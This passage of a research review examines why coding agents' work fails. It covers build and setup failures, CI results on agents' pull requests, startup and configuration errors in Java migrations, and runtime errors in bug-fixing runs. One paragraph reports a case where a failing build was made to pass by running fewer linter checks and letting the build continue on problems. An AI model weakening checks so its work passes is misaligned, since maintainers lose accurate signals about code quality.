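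In 67 of the 182 failed runs examined in detail (37%), the agent got stuck building the container, installing the tool or compiling the project. In 73 (40%), it had the tool installed but used it incorrectly or could not prepare its input. A run could belong to more than one category.

In one failed run, an agent used all 120 of its steps trying to build WALA, a Java analysis tool. It tried different build systems, different Java versions, and versions of WALA that do not exist. The build failed because one part of WALA needs a C++ compiler, which was not installed.

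An experiment supports the view that long logs make such causes harder to find. Bouzenia and colleagues designed AnalysisAgent, one of the four agents, to shorten each log to its beginning, its end and any lines that match known error patterns. With DeepSeek-V3.2, it completed 89% of the tasks, compared with 51% when it was given the raw logs. The researchers ran each version only once, but a difference of about 13 tasks out of 35 is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

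Agents also carried out steps in the wrong order. Some tried to copy a project into a container that did not exist yet, or to run an analysis before installing its dependencies. They then got an error about a missing file or program, and often responded by installing more packages. In one run, an agent lost 17 of its 25 steps because it had started several package installations at once that blocked each other.

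Build errors accounted for 60% of the failures of an agent that wrote complete scripts in advance, but only 7% of those of AnalysisAgent, which works in fixed stages.

Some agents that completed the setup also got stuck on compiler errors. In a third of the failing runs, the agent hit at least three compilation errors in a row and did not resolve them. In one of these runs, the agent spent 42 steps on build problems and then made five successive mistakes in code that used WALA's functions.

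### Automatic checks on agents' pull requests

Many projects automatically build and test every proposed change, a practice called continuous integration (CI). Projects on GitHub usually use GitHub Actions for this. Its results show how agents' changes fare in real projects, but CI failures are a much broader category than compilation errors, because the checks may also run tests, look for style problems or build the program on several operating systems.

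#### How often the checks fail

*When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations* (Ghaleb, 2026) analysed 99,930 completed CI runs for about 31,000 pull requests by five agents. About 75% of the runs succeeded. The rate was nearly the same whether or not the agent had changed the CI settings, so those changes do not appear to make failures more likely.

*Reliability of AI Bots Footprints in GitHub Actions CI/CD Workflows* (Shah, Habib and colleagues, 2026) used the same collection of pull requests but counted only runs that the agents had triggered. It also left out runs that neither succeeded nor failed, such as cancelled ones. By its figures, about 81% of 61,837 runs succeeded.

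The two studies disagree about which agents do best. The first column below covers pull requests that did not change the CI settings.

| Agent | Success, all runs | Success, runs triggered by the agent | Number of runs triggered by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devin | 81% | 77% | 43,852 |
| Cursor | 79% | 72% | 3,031 |
| Claude Code | 72% | 65% | 37 |
| Copilot | 69% | 93% | 14,179 |
| Codex | 64% | 94% | 180 |

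Codex had the lowest success rate in the first study and the highest in the second. The second figure is not representative because it is based on only 180 runs, even though Codex wrote almost 22,000 of the pull requests. Claude Code's 37 runs are too few to interpret. Copilot's difference is harder to explain. The second study left out cancelled runs, which should raise success rates, but Devin's and Cursor's rates are lower there than in the first. Ranking the agents from either study alone would be unreliable.

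Reported failure rates also depend on how researchers count. One pull request can trigger many runs, so a few troublesome changes can lower the overall success rate when each run is counted separately. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) instead gives each pull request a single result, which is a failure unless every check succeeds. GitHub requests new checks whenever someone adds a commit, according to the paper. This stricter rule would produce a higher failure rate from the same data.

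Some build failures are unrelated to the agent's change. *Is this Build Failure Related to my Patch?* (2026) identified 10,316 possible cases in which an earlier or separate change had broken the build, and examined a sample by hand. Neither Ghaleb nor Shah and colleagues separate out such cases.

#### Which step fails

Neither study reports how many runs failed during compilation and how many during tests or other checks. The best available evidence comes from studies of why maintainers rejected agents' pull requests. Those studies cover only a selected group of failures.

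Ehsani, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, examined a sample of 600 rejected pull requests. Failed builds or tests were the main reason for rejection in 99 (17%), fewer than lack of any real review (228) or duplication of other work (142). In the full set of 33,596 pull requests, each additional failed check was associated with about 15% lower odds of acceptance.

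Two studies looked only at bug fixes. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) attributes 21 of 306 rejections (6.9%) to CI failures. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) separates failed tests from failed builds and attributes 50 of Codex's 91 unmerged fixes to failed tests, so tests were a bigger obstacle than compilation for Codex. The shares differ too much between the studies for any of them to be a good estimate for agents in general.

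*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) describes a change that was stopped because an agent's build configuration failed with version 1.24.1 of the Go language. The agent had not allowed for incompatible tool versions. The revision updated the linter (a program that looks for suspicious code), ran fewer of its checks, and let the build continue when it found problems. The build then worked, partly because the checks were less strict.

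#### The missing human baseline

A failure rate of 19% to 25% is hard to interpret because neither Ghaleb nor Shah and colleagues give the rate for people working on the same projects. Chouchen and colleagues studied 11,771 pull requests from both agents and people. According to *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows* (2026), they found that agents fixed CI failures faster than people did, but that people were still involved in resolving them. This difference in repair speed does not show that agents cause fewer failures.

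*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) compares agents' and people's pull requests in the same repositories after maintainers have merged them. Within 30 days, 4.5% of the agents' pull requests needed a fix that the researchers could verify, and the odds of needing one were 1.62 times as high as for human pull requests. This does not prove that agents write worse code, because they may work on different kinds of tasks. The figures cover problems that the automatic checks and reviewers missed, rather than failed checks.

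## Packaging, configuration and startup errors that a successful build does not reveal

A program can pass every build check and still crash just after launch, because most builds don't check the files, settings and outside services that it looks up only when it runs.

### What a program looks up only when it runs

Some names in a program are plain text to the compiler. Suppose the notes service runs on Jakarta EE. Its Java code asks for a set of database settings by name, and a file called `persistence.xml` defines them:

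```java
@PersistenceContext(unitName = "notes")
EntityManager database;
```

```xml
<persistence-unit name="note">
```

The name `"notes"` in the Java code differs by one letter from the name in the XML file, so the service will not find its settings. The compiler accepts the Java code because `"notes"` is valid text, and it never reads the XML file. Maven copies the XML file into the archive without comparing it with the code. The error appears only when the server starts the application and looks for settings called "notes".

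Moving an application to another framework often creates new names of this kind. Pavuluri and colleagues give an example from the veterinary clinic application in SCARFBENCH. In the Spring version, one database class is a three-line interface, and Spring generates the working code. The experts' Jakarta EE version needs a 14-line class, hand-written database queries, separate settings files and a name that matches between Java and XML. The queries are text, so the compiler does not catch a misspelled field name in them either.

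Frameworks also connect a program's components at launch. A class doesn't create the objects it needs. It lists them, and the framework creates them and passes them in. This is called dependency injection, although the "dependencies" here are usually other parts of the same program. In Spring, the PDF feature might look like this:

```java
@RestController
class NoteController {
    NoteController(PdfExporter exporter) { ... }
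}

class SimplePdfExporter implements PdfExporter { ... }
```

`NoteController` needs a `PdfExporter`, and `SimplePdfExporter` is one. The code compiles because all the types exist and match. But by default Spring creates objects only from classes with an annotation such as `@Component`, which the agent left off `SimplePdfExporter`. Spring therefore has no `PdfExporter` to pass to `NoteController`, and the service fails to start.

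Java loads most libraries on demand, one class at a time. Database code usually refers only to a general interface, and the program looks for a suitable driver when it opens its first connection. The code therefore compiles even if the driver is missing from the artifact.

A build is even less able to check the database itself, which may run on another machine and may be down or reject the password when the service starts weeks later.

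Developers accept these late lookups because they let the same artifact run with different settings on a laptop, a test server and a production server. They don't have to recompile it to change a database address, for example.

### The first stage that can detect each mistake

The table follows ten mistakes through the stages for a typical Spring service in a container. "Passes" means the stage succeeds despite the mistake, and "Fails" marks the first stage that can detect it.

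| Mistake | Dependency resolution | Compilation | Packaging | Startup | Behavioural tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library version that nobody published | Fails | | | | |
| Misspelled Java method name | Passes | Fails | | | |
| Dockerfile copies a file that does not exist | Passes | Passes | Fails | | |
| Launch command names a file that the build does not produce | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails | |
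| Missing configuration file that the service reads at launch | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails | |
| No component of the required type | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails | |
| Library present for compilation but not at runtime, needed at launch | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails | |
| Wrong database address, with a connection opened at launch | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails | |
| Service listens on the wrong port | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |
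| Wrong path in a setting that only a rare task uses | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails only if a test triggers the task |

An error can appear earlier or later depending on how the project is set up. If the service connects to its database on the first request instead of at launch, a wrong database address shows up only in the behavioural tests. If one of the project's own tests starts the whole Spring application during the build, a missing component will make that test fail before Maven packages anything.

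Quarkus connects most components during the build, so the missing `PdfExporter` would normally stop a Quarkus build. A benchmark would then count the same mistake as a build failure for Quarkus and a startup failure for Spring. Some of the differences between target frameworks in SCARFBENCH may therefore reflect when each framework checks its components, as well as how many mistakes the agents made.

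### Startup errors in migrated Java applications

For SCARFBENCH, experts inspected failed migrations and drew up a list of error categories. Two language models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, then independently labelled every failure, and the experts settled the disagreements. The models agreed fairly well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.72 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect), but SCARFBENCH did not check the models separately against human labels.

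The table shows each category as a percentage of the agent's startup failures. The first number is for small applications and the second for whole ones.

| Kind of startup error | Claude Code | Gemini CLI | Codex | OpenCode | Qwen CLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing file or artifact | 22 / 28 | 40 / 32 | 33 / 40 | 14 / 21 | 20 / 40 |
| Configuration or general startup error | 29 / 6 | 22 / 16 | 34 / 13 | 50 / 21 | 43 / 13 |
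| Network error or timeout | 40 / 17 | 4 / 8 | 16 / 13 | 15 / 11 | 11 / 20 |
| Container exit | 4 / 11 | 21 / 8 | 4 / 0 | 9 / 7 | 8 / 7 |
| Components, database or class loading | 4 / 38 | 12 / 36 | 13 / 33 | 12 / 39 | 17 / 20 |

The clearest pattern is in the last row, where errors with components, databases and class loading make up at most 17% of startup failures on small applications, but a third or more on whole applications for every agent except Qwen CLI. Whole applications have more components and outside services to connect.

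Smaller differences mean little because Codex's percentages for whole applications could come from as few as 15 startup failures, in which case one failure would account for about 7 percentage points.

#### Launch commands and missing files

Java applications come in two common kinds of archive. Java can launch a suitably packaged JAR directly, while a WAR is traditionally for a separate server to load. In one failed migration, `pom.xml` told Maven to build a WAR, but the launch command looked for a JAR:

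```
Error: Unable to access jarfile target/*.jar
```

The asterisk is still in the message because no file matched the pattern. Maven had packaged the project as `pom.xml` specified, and the launch command would have worked with a JAR, so neither was wrong on its own. According to Pavuluri and colleagues, mismatches between packaging and launch commands are the most common errors in the first row of the table.

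In SCARFBENCH, the Spring version of the stock-trading application produces a WAR, while the Quarkus version produces a JAR and its launch command runs `target/quarkus-app/quarkus-run.jar`. An agent migrating the application between the two has to change the archive type, folder and file name together.

The same row includes services that could not find `application.properties` or `META-INF/persistence.xml`. Maven does not check which files a program will load. By default it packages whatever is in the project's resources folder, so if the agent saved a configuration file somewhere else, Maven leaves it out without warning.

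The "container exit" category overlaps with this one. In its example, the Dockerfile called `gradlew`, a script for the Gradle build tool, in a project that had only Maven files, so the command also named a missing file.

#### Components and classes that are missing at launch

The typical error message for a missing component in Spring is "No qualifying bean of type 'com.example.UserService'". A bean is an object that the framework creates and manages.

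An application can also fail to start because two of its components conflict. One migrated application had two components that could each run background tasks, and the framework stopped because nothing specified which to use. Another had two classes called `StatusResource`. Java allows this if the classes are in different packages, but Spring gave both components the same name and stopped with an error. An agent could cause this by writing a new version of a class without deleting the old one, though Pavuluri and colleagues do not say what happened in this case.

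Their example of a class that is available to the compiler but missing at runtime is "NoClassDefFoundError: javax/persistence/Entity". A wrong scope in the manifest can cause this error, as in the earlier PDF example. The `javax` prefix suggests another possible cause. Jakarta EE, formerly Java EE, changed its package prefix from `javax` to `jakarta`. An agent can update every name in the application's source code but keep an old library that still uses `javax` internally. The compiler does not recompile that library, so the error appears only when the library runs.

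#### Databases that do not answer and servers that start slowly

When a service can't reach its database, the cause is often the hostname `localhost`, which means "this machine". On a developer's laptop, the service and the database may run on the same machine, so `localhost:5432` works. Inside a container, the setting is still valid, but `localhost` means the container itself. If the database runs in its own container, the service has to use that container's name instead.

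Timeouts are harder to interpret. In one example, the grading software timed out after 90 seconds while the Open Liberty server was still installing features that the application needed. The application might have started with a longer time limit, but the agent could perhaps have avoided the delay by installing the features while building the image.

Slow starts like this may explain why network errors and timeouts make up 40% of Claude Code's startup failures on small applications. With guides, Claude Code started none of the small applications it built for Jakarta EE. These account for about half of its small-application startup failures, based on the results for each direction of migration. Gemini CLI started most of its small Jakarta EE applications, so the time limit alone cannot be the cause. Pavuluri and colleagues do not break down startup errors by target framework, so the link to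 slow starts remains a guess.

#### A catch-all category

The second row is broader than its name suggests. Besides malformed settings and unknown property names, it includes calls to features that the target framework lacks and any startup exception without a more specific cause. OpenCode's 50% on small applications is therefore an upper limit on the share due to configuration. Pavuluri and colleagues report that the most common single mistake in the row is a wrong port number.

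### One wrong port number and its many labels

Open Liberty listens on port 9080 by default, and Spring on port 8080. An agent that moves the notes service from Open Liberty to Spring might keep the old port by setting `server.port=9080` in `application.properties`.

A Maven build can succeed even when `application.properties` sets a different port from the one the tests use. Fetching libraries doesn't involve the port, the compiler doesn't read the file, and Maven copies it into the JAR unchanged. At launch, Spring reads the setting and opens port 9080. The port is free, so the log shows a normal start. The tests then send their requests to port 8080, where nothing is listening, and they all fail with a network error.

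The service failed only because it listened on port 9080 and the tests called a different port. The network, the request-handling code and the port number itself were all fine.

This mistake can get at least four labels:

- By cause, it is a configuration error.
- SCARFBENCH gives it as an example of a configuration or startup error at the deployment stage.
- SCARFBENCH also gives it as an example of a network or infrastructure failure at the test stage.
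- In ABC-Bench, it would probably fall under "Other", which covers port conflicts and connectivity failures.

The stage at which the error appears depends on how the grading software checks that a service is ready. The notes service passes startup and fails the tests if the software waits for a line in the log, but it fails at startup if the software sends a request to port 8080. SCARFBENCH gives "Connection refused: localhost:8080" as an example of a network error at startup, which could well be the same mistake.

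On small applications, network and infrastructure failures make up 33% to 62% of each agent's test failures and are the largest category for four of the five agents. The category also includes timeouts and some wrong responses, such as a web page where the test expected data. Pavuluri and colleagues do not report how many of these failures come from the port. If a large share do, many services that failed on behaviour never received a request, and their scores are weak evidence of whether the agent preserved the application's behaviour.

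### Missing files and packages in Dockerfiles

In ABC-Bench, agents often have to write the Dockerfile, using the Python sample described earlier as a reference. The task that Yang and colleagues print in full uses a Java 21 project, so the agent has to replace almost every line of the sample. The image needs Java instead of Python, the code must be compiled, and the launch command must name the resulting JAR.

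Paths are easy to get wrong in Docker because those in copy instructions are relative to the project folder, while those in the launch command are relative to a folder inside the finished image, which may be arranged differently. Docker checks the paths of the files to be copied while it builds the image, but it tries the launch command's path only when someone starts the container.

The graded image also lacks any system library that the agent installed by hand in its own workspace, unless the Dockerfile installs it too.

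Yang and colleagues call these two kinds of error "Path Missing" and "Dependency Missing". The first covers wrong copy instructions, missing project folders, and startup scripts that refer to missing configuration files. The second covers missing language packages, PHP extensions, Java runtimes and system libraries. Both include mistakes made outside the Dockerfile.

Qwen3-8B, the smallest model in the comparison, had 76 missing-path errors, and GPT-5 had 19. Qwen3-8B also failed more of its attempts across the whole benchmark, about 92% compared with about 51% for GPT-5. If the error counts cover the same attempts, Qwen3-8B still had roughly twice as many missing-path errors per failed attempt.

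For missing dependencies, Yang and colleagues provide a chart but no counts in the text. They say only that missing paths and missing dependencies together make up a significant portion of the failures. The most common error for Qwen3-Coder-480B, an open programming model, was faulty logic (49 cases), as it was for GPT-5.

Qwen3-8B may have had many missing paths partly because it stopped early. It averaged about 10 turns per attempt, compared with more than 60 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Ten turns leave little room to write the code, build the image, start the service and correct a path. The model may have stopped early because it was too weak to make further progress.

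### Settings that fail long after startup

A service can start successfully with incorrect settings because it may not read some of them for days. *Early Detection of Configuration Errors to Reduce Failure Damage* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2016) described this problem in software run by people, well before coding agents existed, and called such mistakes latent configuration errors.

In one example, an administrator of Squid, a program that passes web traffic between users and websites, set `diskd_program` to a path that did not exist. Squid used this setting only when it rotated its logs, closing the current log file and starting a new one, so it started normally and served requests for days. When it rotated the logs, it hung for more than seven hours, and finding the cause took 48 hours. Squid's developers then added a startup check that the path exists. That check would still miss a file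 of the wrong type or one that Squid had no permission to run.

Xu and colleagues found that latent errors caused 47.6% of customers' configuration problems at an unnamed large storage company, but 75% of the most severe ones. Latent errors also took about 30% longer to diagnose on average. They are probably more severe because many of the settings involved control what happens in an emergency. If the settings for switching to a backup server are wrong, nobody notices until the main server fails, and then the backup fails too.

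Xu and colleagues also read the source code of six widely used systems, including the MySQL database and the Apache web server, to examine settings for error handling, backup and recovery. The share of these settings with no dedicated check at startup ranged from 14% in MySQL to 93% in HDFS, a distributed file system. Mistakes in some of them still show up early because the program uses those settings while starting, which left between 4.7% and 38.6% with no early check of any kind. The researchers chose the types of settings most likely to hide errors, so these figures don't apply to settings in general.

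The tool PCHECK finds the code that would later use a setting and runs a safe imitation of that code at startup. It detected more than 75% of 58 real latent errors, so adding a startup check can catch many errors that would otherwise appear later.

According to Xu and colleagues, administrators miss these mistakes because most do not know when the program uses each setting, and they check their work by starting the system and trying a few small tasks. A coding agent that launches a service and sends it a few requests is testing it in much the same way. SCARFBENCH and ABC-Bench also test a newly started service from outside, so a service could pass every test with a wrong setting for backups or log rotation. Their scores therefore do not measure how many latent errors agents make.

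### When production differs from the test machine

A setting can work in every test and still be wrong for production, because a developer's machine usually has less data, fewer users and simpler versions of the surrounding services. For example, the Quarkus version of SCARFBENCH's stock-trading application passes messages through memory during development and testing. If a production version used a separate message broker, those tests would not reveal a wrong broker address.

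*Automated Reasoning and Detection of Specious Configuration in Large Systems* (Hu, Huang and Huang, 2020) studies settings that are valid but make a production system unexpectedly slow. For instance, the notes service might allow only two database connections at a time, which is enough for one tester but would make a thousand users queue. No stage in the table above would detect this unless the tests imitated production load.

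The production build can also contain different libraries from the ones the developer intended. Buffer, which makes social media management tools, describes in an incident report how a dependency change merged for one backend service unexpectedly rewrote a lock file shared by the whole codebase. This changed the libraries in the code that runs in users' browsers. The company's Publish application then got stuck on its loading screen for about 25 minutes, while the backend services stayed healthy.

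The engineers restored the old lock file to undo the change, but that did not trigger a new build of the browser code, so their first deployment changed nothing and they had to deploy again. A correct manifest or lock file has no effect on users until someone builds a new artifact from it.

### An automated upgrade that failed at Spotify

Checks can also miss a bad upgrade at a company with extensive experience automating upgrades. Spotify runs nearly 3,000 production services, and for years its Fleet Management system has changed code across many of them every day. It merges most of these changes automatically once they pass safety checks. Singer, Spotify's head of technology and platforms, reports in *AI Changed How Spotify Builds* (September 2026) that one automated dependency upgrade passed the checks in 2026 but failed in production and affected users.

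The account doesn't name the library or explain what went wrong. The upgraded service may have failed to start, or started and behaved differently.

In response, Spotify is strengthening its safeguards and expanding its ability to roll back to earlier versions. It also now schedules automated changes for the working hours of the teams that own the services. The last two measures should shorten the time that users are affected by a bad upgrade, though they would not prevent one.

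Singer does not say whether a language model was involved, and Spotify's other accounts are consistent with either possibility. Spotify's *1,500+ PRs Later* (2025) explains that Fleet Management automated much of the routine maintenance before the company had a coding agent, but more complex changes still needed many people. According to Spotify's *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint*, the company used increasingly complicated rule-based scripts for those changes, then built Honk, an agent that runs Anthropic's Claude. A script could have made a simple version change without a model. If the upgrade also required changes to the code, Honk may have made them.

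The incident is therefore evidence of what automated checks can miss. It cannot be counted as a coding agent's mistake, even though Luo and colleagues cite it when they introduce DepBench.

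## Errors after the program has started

A running service can still hit an error while handling a request, lack a function that users need, or return a wrong answer. Suppose the agent's code for exporting notes as PDFs breaks on an empty note. The web framework normally catches the error and sends a "500" response, and the service keeps running. If the export code isn't connected to a web address, the user gets "404 Not Found". If the service returns a PDF of someone else's note, the response is still "200", the code for success.

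A crash usually leaves a log entry with the line of code where it happened. A 404 is harder to interpret, because it is also the correct response when the requested item doesn't exist. A wrong answer may leave no trace, so the only way to find it is to check the content.

### Failed tests in migrated Java applications

Pavuluri and colleagues sort the test failures in SCARFBENCH into four kinds. The table shows each kind as a percentage of the agent's test failures, first for small applications and then for whole ones. An endpoint is a web address where the service handles a particular request.

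| Kind of test failure | Claude Code | Gemini CLI | Codex | OpenCode | Qwen CLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing endpoint (404) | 26 / 41 | 15 / 60 | 28 / 20 | 31 / 0 | 37 / 0 |
| Server error (500 or similar) | 0 / 6 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 4 / 100 | 10 / 100 |
| Wrong content | 23 / 35 | 23 / 20 | 25 / 40 | 22 / 0 | 19 / 0 |
| Network or infrastructure | 51 / 18 | 62 / 20 | 47 / 40 | 42 / 0 | 33 / 0 |

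The two values of 100% mean very little, because OpenCode got only two whole applications running and Qwen CLI got only three. The percentages for Gemini CLI and Codex on whole applications are all multiples of 20, so each agent's percentages could come from as few as five failures.

Server errors are rare on small applications, but the table probably undercounts them. One of the paper's examples of wrong content is a test that expected a 200 response and received a 500, which is a server error. The wrong-content row also includes valid requests that the migrated service rejects because it validates input differently from the original.

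The network row also mixes different kinds of error. It includes services on the wrong port, pages that moved from `/index.xhtml` to `/index`, and web forms whose fields have new internal names, so the test can't find the email address box. A moved page could equally count as a missing endpoint. The rows are therefore only a rough guide to how many services crashed, lacked a function or answered wrongly.

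An agent can lose part of an application without causing an error at compilation or startup. In one case, the original application had a page at `/order.xhtml` and a SOAP service, an older kind of interface through which programs exchange XML messages. The agent converted the SOAP service to REST, a simpler style based on ordinary web requests, but did not carry over the page. The new service compiled and started, presumably because the page was a separate template file that the Java code didn't need. The test that requested the page got a 404.

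In another example, `/api/users` returned a 404 because the framework had not registered the code that handles that address. Fixing this may only require adding a missing annotation or setting, whereas someone has to rebuild the lost order page.

### Why only one migration passed every test

The five agents made about 2,040 attempts in total, and one attempt passed its full set of tests. Pavuluri and colleagues do not name the migration that passed or explain why the other attempts did not.

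This is partly because most attempts never reached the tests. The published startup rates imply that about 550 services started, roughly a quarter of the attempts. The rest scored zero.

The all-or-nothing rule also lowers the number of complete successes. Small applications have between 4 and 25 tests, apart from one Quarkus version with a single test, and whole applications have between 9 and 62. A service with a 90% chance of passing each of ten tests, independently of the others, would pass all ten only 35% of the time. But 550 such services would still produce about 190 complete successes, so the services that ran must have been much worse than this example.

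The results for each direction of migration suggest why. These are averages across the five agents, for small applications with guides.

| Direction | Services that started | Individual tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Quarkus to Spring | 63% | 30% |
| Spring to Quarkus | 59% | 33% |
| Jakarta EE to Quarkus | 44% | 3% |
| Jakarta EE to Spring | 43% | 3% |
| Spring to Jakarta EE | 36% | 2% |
| Quarkus to Jakarta EE | 30% | 3% |

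Once they were running, services that agents moved between Spring and Quarkus passed roughly half of their tests, while those moved to or from Jakarta EE passed less than a tenth.

One mistake that affects every test could cause such a low rate, while separate mistakes in individual features probably would not. The wrong port is a plausible cause, because the Jakarta EE versions run on Open Liberty, which does not use the tests' port 8080 by default. Changed page addresses are another, because Jakarta EE's page technology conventionally uses `.xhtml`. This is an inference, as the paper does not break down the types of test failure by direction.

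The results without guides fit this explanation. Without guides, migrations from Jakarta EE to Spring started only 14% of the time but passed 7% of the tests, compared with 43% and 3% with guides. From Jakarta EE to Quarkus, the rates were 20% and 9% without guides, and 44% and 3% with them. Unlike the sample guide, the longer prompt told agents to run and test the application, and a single request to port 8080 is enough to show that the application isn't responding there.

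#### Tests that accept a wrong answer

SCARFBENCH's tests may also miss some wrong answers. When a user buys 100 shares, the written specification for the stock-trading application requires the service to charge a $24.95 fee, deduct the fee and the cost of the shares from the user's balance, and record the new holding.

The automated test buys 10 shares and checks only that the resulting page contains a word such as "order" or "buy". The test for the Quarkus version also accepts "error". A service that charged the wrong amount would pass, and one that refused the purchase might pass too.

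Other tests check more. One requests two stock quotes and passes only if the response is successful and contains exactly two items, but it doesn't check the prices. At least for this application, there may be more wrong answers than the tests detected.

### Research software that looks ready but fails its experiment

In DeployBench, 99 of the 181 failed runs passed the scan for common errors and then failed the check specific to the paper. Wang and colleagues call the machines in these runs only superficially runnable.

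The category containing these 99 programs includes crashes as well as wrong results. The AdaLoRA experiment, for example, crashed because a package was missing. To pass, it had to run on the graphics processor without crashing and write new, non-empty output files, one of which comes only from the part of the program that implements the paper's method. A run can also be counted among the 99 because a file was missing, a service was unavailable or the program ran on the ordinary processor. The paper does not give separate counts for these causes.

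Wrong numerical results probably account for few of the runtime errors. The AdaLoRA check runs only a few training steps, far too few to reproduce the paper's accuracy. It can confirm that the main parts of the program work together, but it could easily miss a subtle calculation error.

#### The five root causes

The agent that inspected the failed machines found five recurring causes. Its diagnosis covers all 181 failures and does not explain the 99 separately. For each cause, the table shows how many tasks had at least one failed run with that cause.

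| Root cause | 19 tasks that every model failed | 31 tasks that some models failed |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or incompatible packages | 17 | 24 |
| Failed builds of compiled components | 18 | 23 |
| Graphics processor setup | 11 | 12 |
| Missing or misplaced programs, data or outputs | 11 | 12 |
| Operating system, virtual machine or background services | 10 | 9 |
| Average number of causes per task | 3.5 | 2.6 |

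Most of these are setup faults rather than errors in the program's logic. This is expected, because the agents did not write the research code and the researchers had already confirmed that it could run.

The task based on the 2014 paper on generative adversarial networks shows how faults can pile up. In this method, one neural network produces artificial images while another learns to tell them from real ones. The graphics-processor version of the task had three faults:

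- The installed version of Theano, the library that performs the calculations, was wrong.
- The CUDA toolkit, NVIDIA's software for programming its graphics processors, was missing.
- The copy of Pylearn2, a machine learning library built on Theano, was out of date.

An agent that corrects only the Theano version still can't run the experiment, and may not see the next error until it tries again. If an agent has an 80% chance of fixing each of three faults, it will fix all three about half the time.

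Wang and colleagues conclude that the tasks every model failed combine more faults than the other tasks. All 19 had at least two faults, and 16 had three or more. Of the other 31 tasks, 26 had at least two and 13 had three or more.

However, the method of counting exaggerates the difference. A task that all five models failed has five failed runs in which the inspecting agent could find a cause, while the other 31 tasks have the remaining 86 failed runs, an average of about 2.8 each. Some of the gap between the averages of 3.5 and 2.6 would therefore appear even if every run had the same number of faults. The averages also don't show how many faults any one machine had, because different models may have made different mistakes on the same task.

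### Logic errors in stronger models

In ABC-Bench, a logic error means that the service builds and runs but behaves incorrectly, for example by returning the wrong status code, sending data in the wrong format or mishandling an unusual request. Logic errors were the most common type for GPT-5 (30 cases) and Qwen3-Coder-480B (49), while the much smaller Qwen3-8B struggled with missing paths. Yang and colleagues conclude that as models improve, their failures shift from basic mistakes to errors in higher-level reasoning.

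The shift is plausible, but it follows partly from the definition, because a service has to run before anyone can find a logic error in it. If a model got better only at writing Dockerfiles, more of its services would run and be tested, so testers could find more logic errors even though its programming was no worse.

The counts also cannot cover every failure. GPT-5 failed about 340 of its 672 attempts, but the largest of the six categories has 30 cases, so the total cannot exceed 180. The counts may come from only one of the three rounds of attempts. In that case, logic errors would be the largest category for both models, at about 27% of GPT-5's failures and 38% of Qwen3-Coder-480B's.

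Three models are too few to establish a trend, and these three don't show a consistent one. Qwen3-Coder-480B had more logic errors than GPT-5 even though its overall score was lower (43% against 49%).

All three models date from 2025, so the counts don't directly measure how the models of December 2026 fail. If newer models set up environments more reliably, logic errors should make up a larger share of the remaining errors, even if they have become rarer overall. The 2026 DepBench results are consistent with this, since wrong output made up a larger share of failed upgrades for GPT-5.5 than for the weaker Gemini 3.5 Flash.

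### Runtime errors while agents fix bugs

Agents also run into errors while they are still working. In *Unveiling Pitfalls*, Chen, Ma and Jiang (2025) extracted the Python errors from 3,977 trajectories of eight agents, submitted between October 2024 and January 2025. The agents were fixing 500 reported bugs from 12 Python projects in SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench whose tasks software engineers had checked. About half of the trajectories contained at least one error.

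The table shows some of the most frequent and most persistent errors. The last column gives the share of distinct errors that an agent hit more than once on the same task.

| Error | What it usually means | Occurrences | Recurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| `ModuleNotFoundError` | Python cannot find a module that the code imports | 1,053 | 14% |
| `TypeError` | A value has the wrong type, or a function call has the wrong arguments | 992 | 18% |
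| `AttributeError` | An object lacks the requested function or field | 841 | 14% |
| `IntegrityError` (Django) | A change breaks a database rule, such as a ban on duplicates | 168 | 58% |
| `SyntaxError` | Python cannot parse the code | 163 | 34% |
| `OSError` | The operating system cannot carry out an operation, such as opening a file | 32 | 71% |

The most common runtime error is `ModuleNotFoundError`, which Chen and colleagues classify with `ImportError` as a dependency error. Together, the two make up about 23% of all occurrences of the 32 common error types. Python looks for a module only when it executes the import, so a mistake that would stop a Java project from compiling appears in Python only at runtime. SWE-bench provides an environment with the project's packages installed, so some of these errors probably came from running a script in the wrong folder rather than from an undeclared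 package.

#### Which errors took the most effort

Chen and colleagues measure an error's difficulty by how often it recurs. By that measure, operating-system and database errors were the hardest to fix, while agents usually got past a missing module quickly. The figure for `OSError` is based on only seven distinct errors, and the figure for Django's `IntegrityError` is based on 26. The `IntegrityError` cases that recurred did so about ten times on average.

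The errors with the highest recurrence rates didn't necessarily take the most effort overall. Missing modules were so common that they recurred in 110 cases, compared with 15 for Django's `IntegrityError` and 5 for `OSError`.

Recurrence is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. An agent fixing a reported bug often writes a script to reproduce it and reruns the script after each change. If the bug is a `TypeError`, the repeated error is part of normal work, and the counts do not separate such cases from the agent's own mistakes.

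#### Errors along the way and final success

Agents that hit errors were no less successful on average. They fixed the bug in 54.6% of attempts with at least one error and 54.4% of those without. The number of errors made a difference, though:

| Errors during the attempt | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| None | 53.8% |
| 1–2 | 58.6% |
| 3–5 | 54.9% |
| 6–10 | 52.1% |
| 11–15 | 37.2% |
| 16–20 | 28.0% |
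| More than 20 | 22.6% |

The paper gives two rates for attempts without errors, 54.4% in its text and 53.8% in this breakdown. Attempts with one or two errors may have done best because in some of them the agent reproduced the bug before trying to fix it.

The large drop after ten errors doesn't prove that errors cause failure, since hard bugs probably produce both more errors and more failed repairs. Agents also took more steps when they hit more errors (a correlation of 0.59), which fits either explanation.

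#### Errors in the final tests

The eight agents left 1,832 bugs unfixed in total. In 83% of these cases, the log of the final tests contained a parsing or runtime error. The code ran and produced nothing worse than a wrong result in only 10%. This looks like the opposite of the pattern in SCARFBENCH, where server errors were rare.

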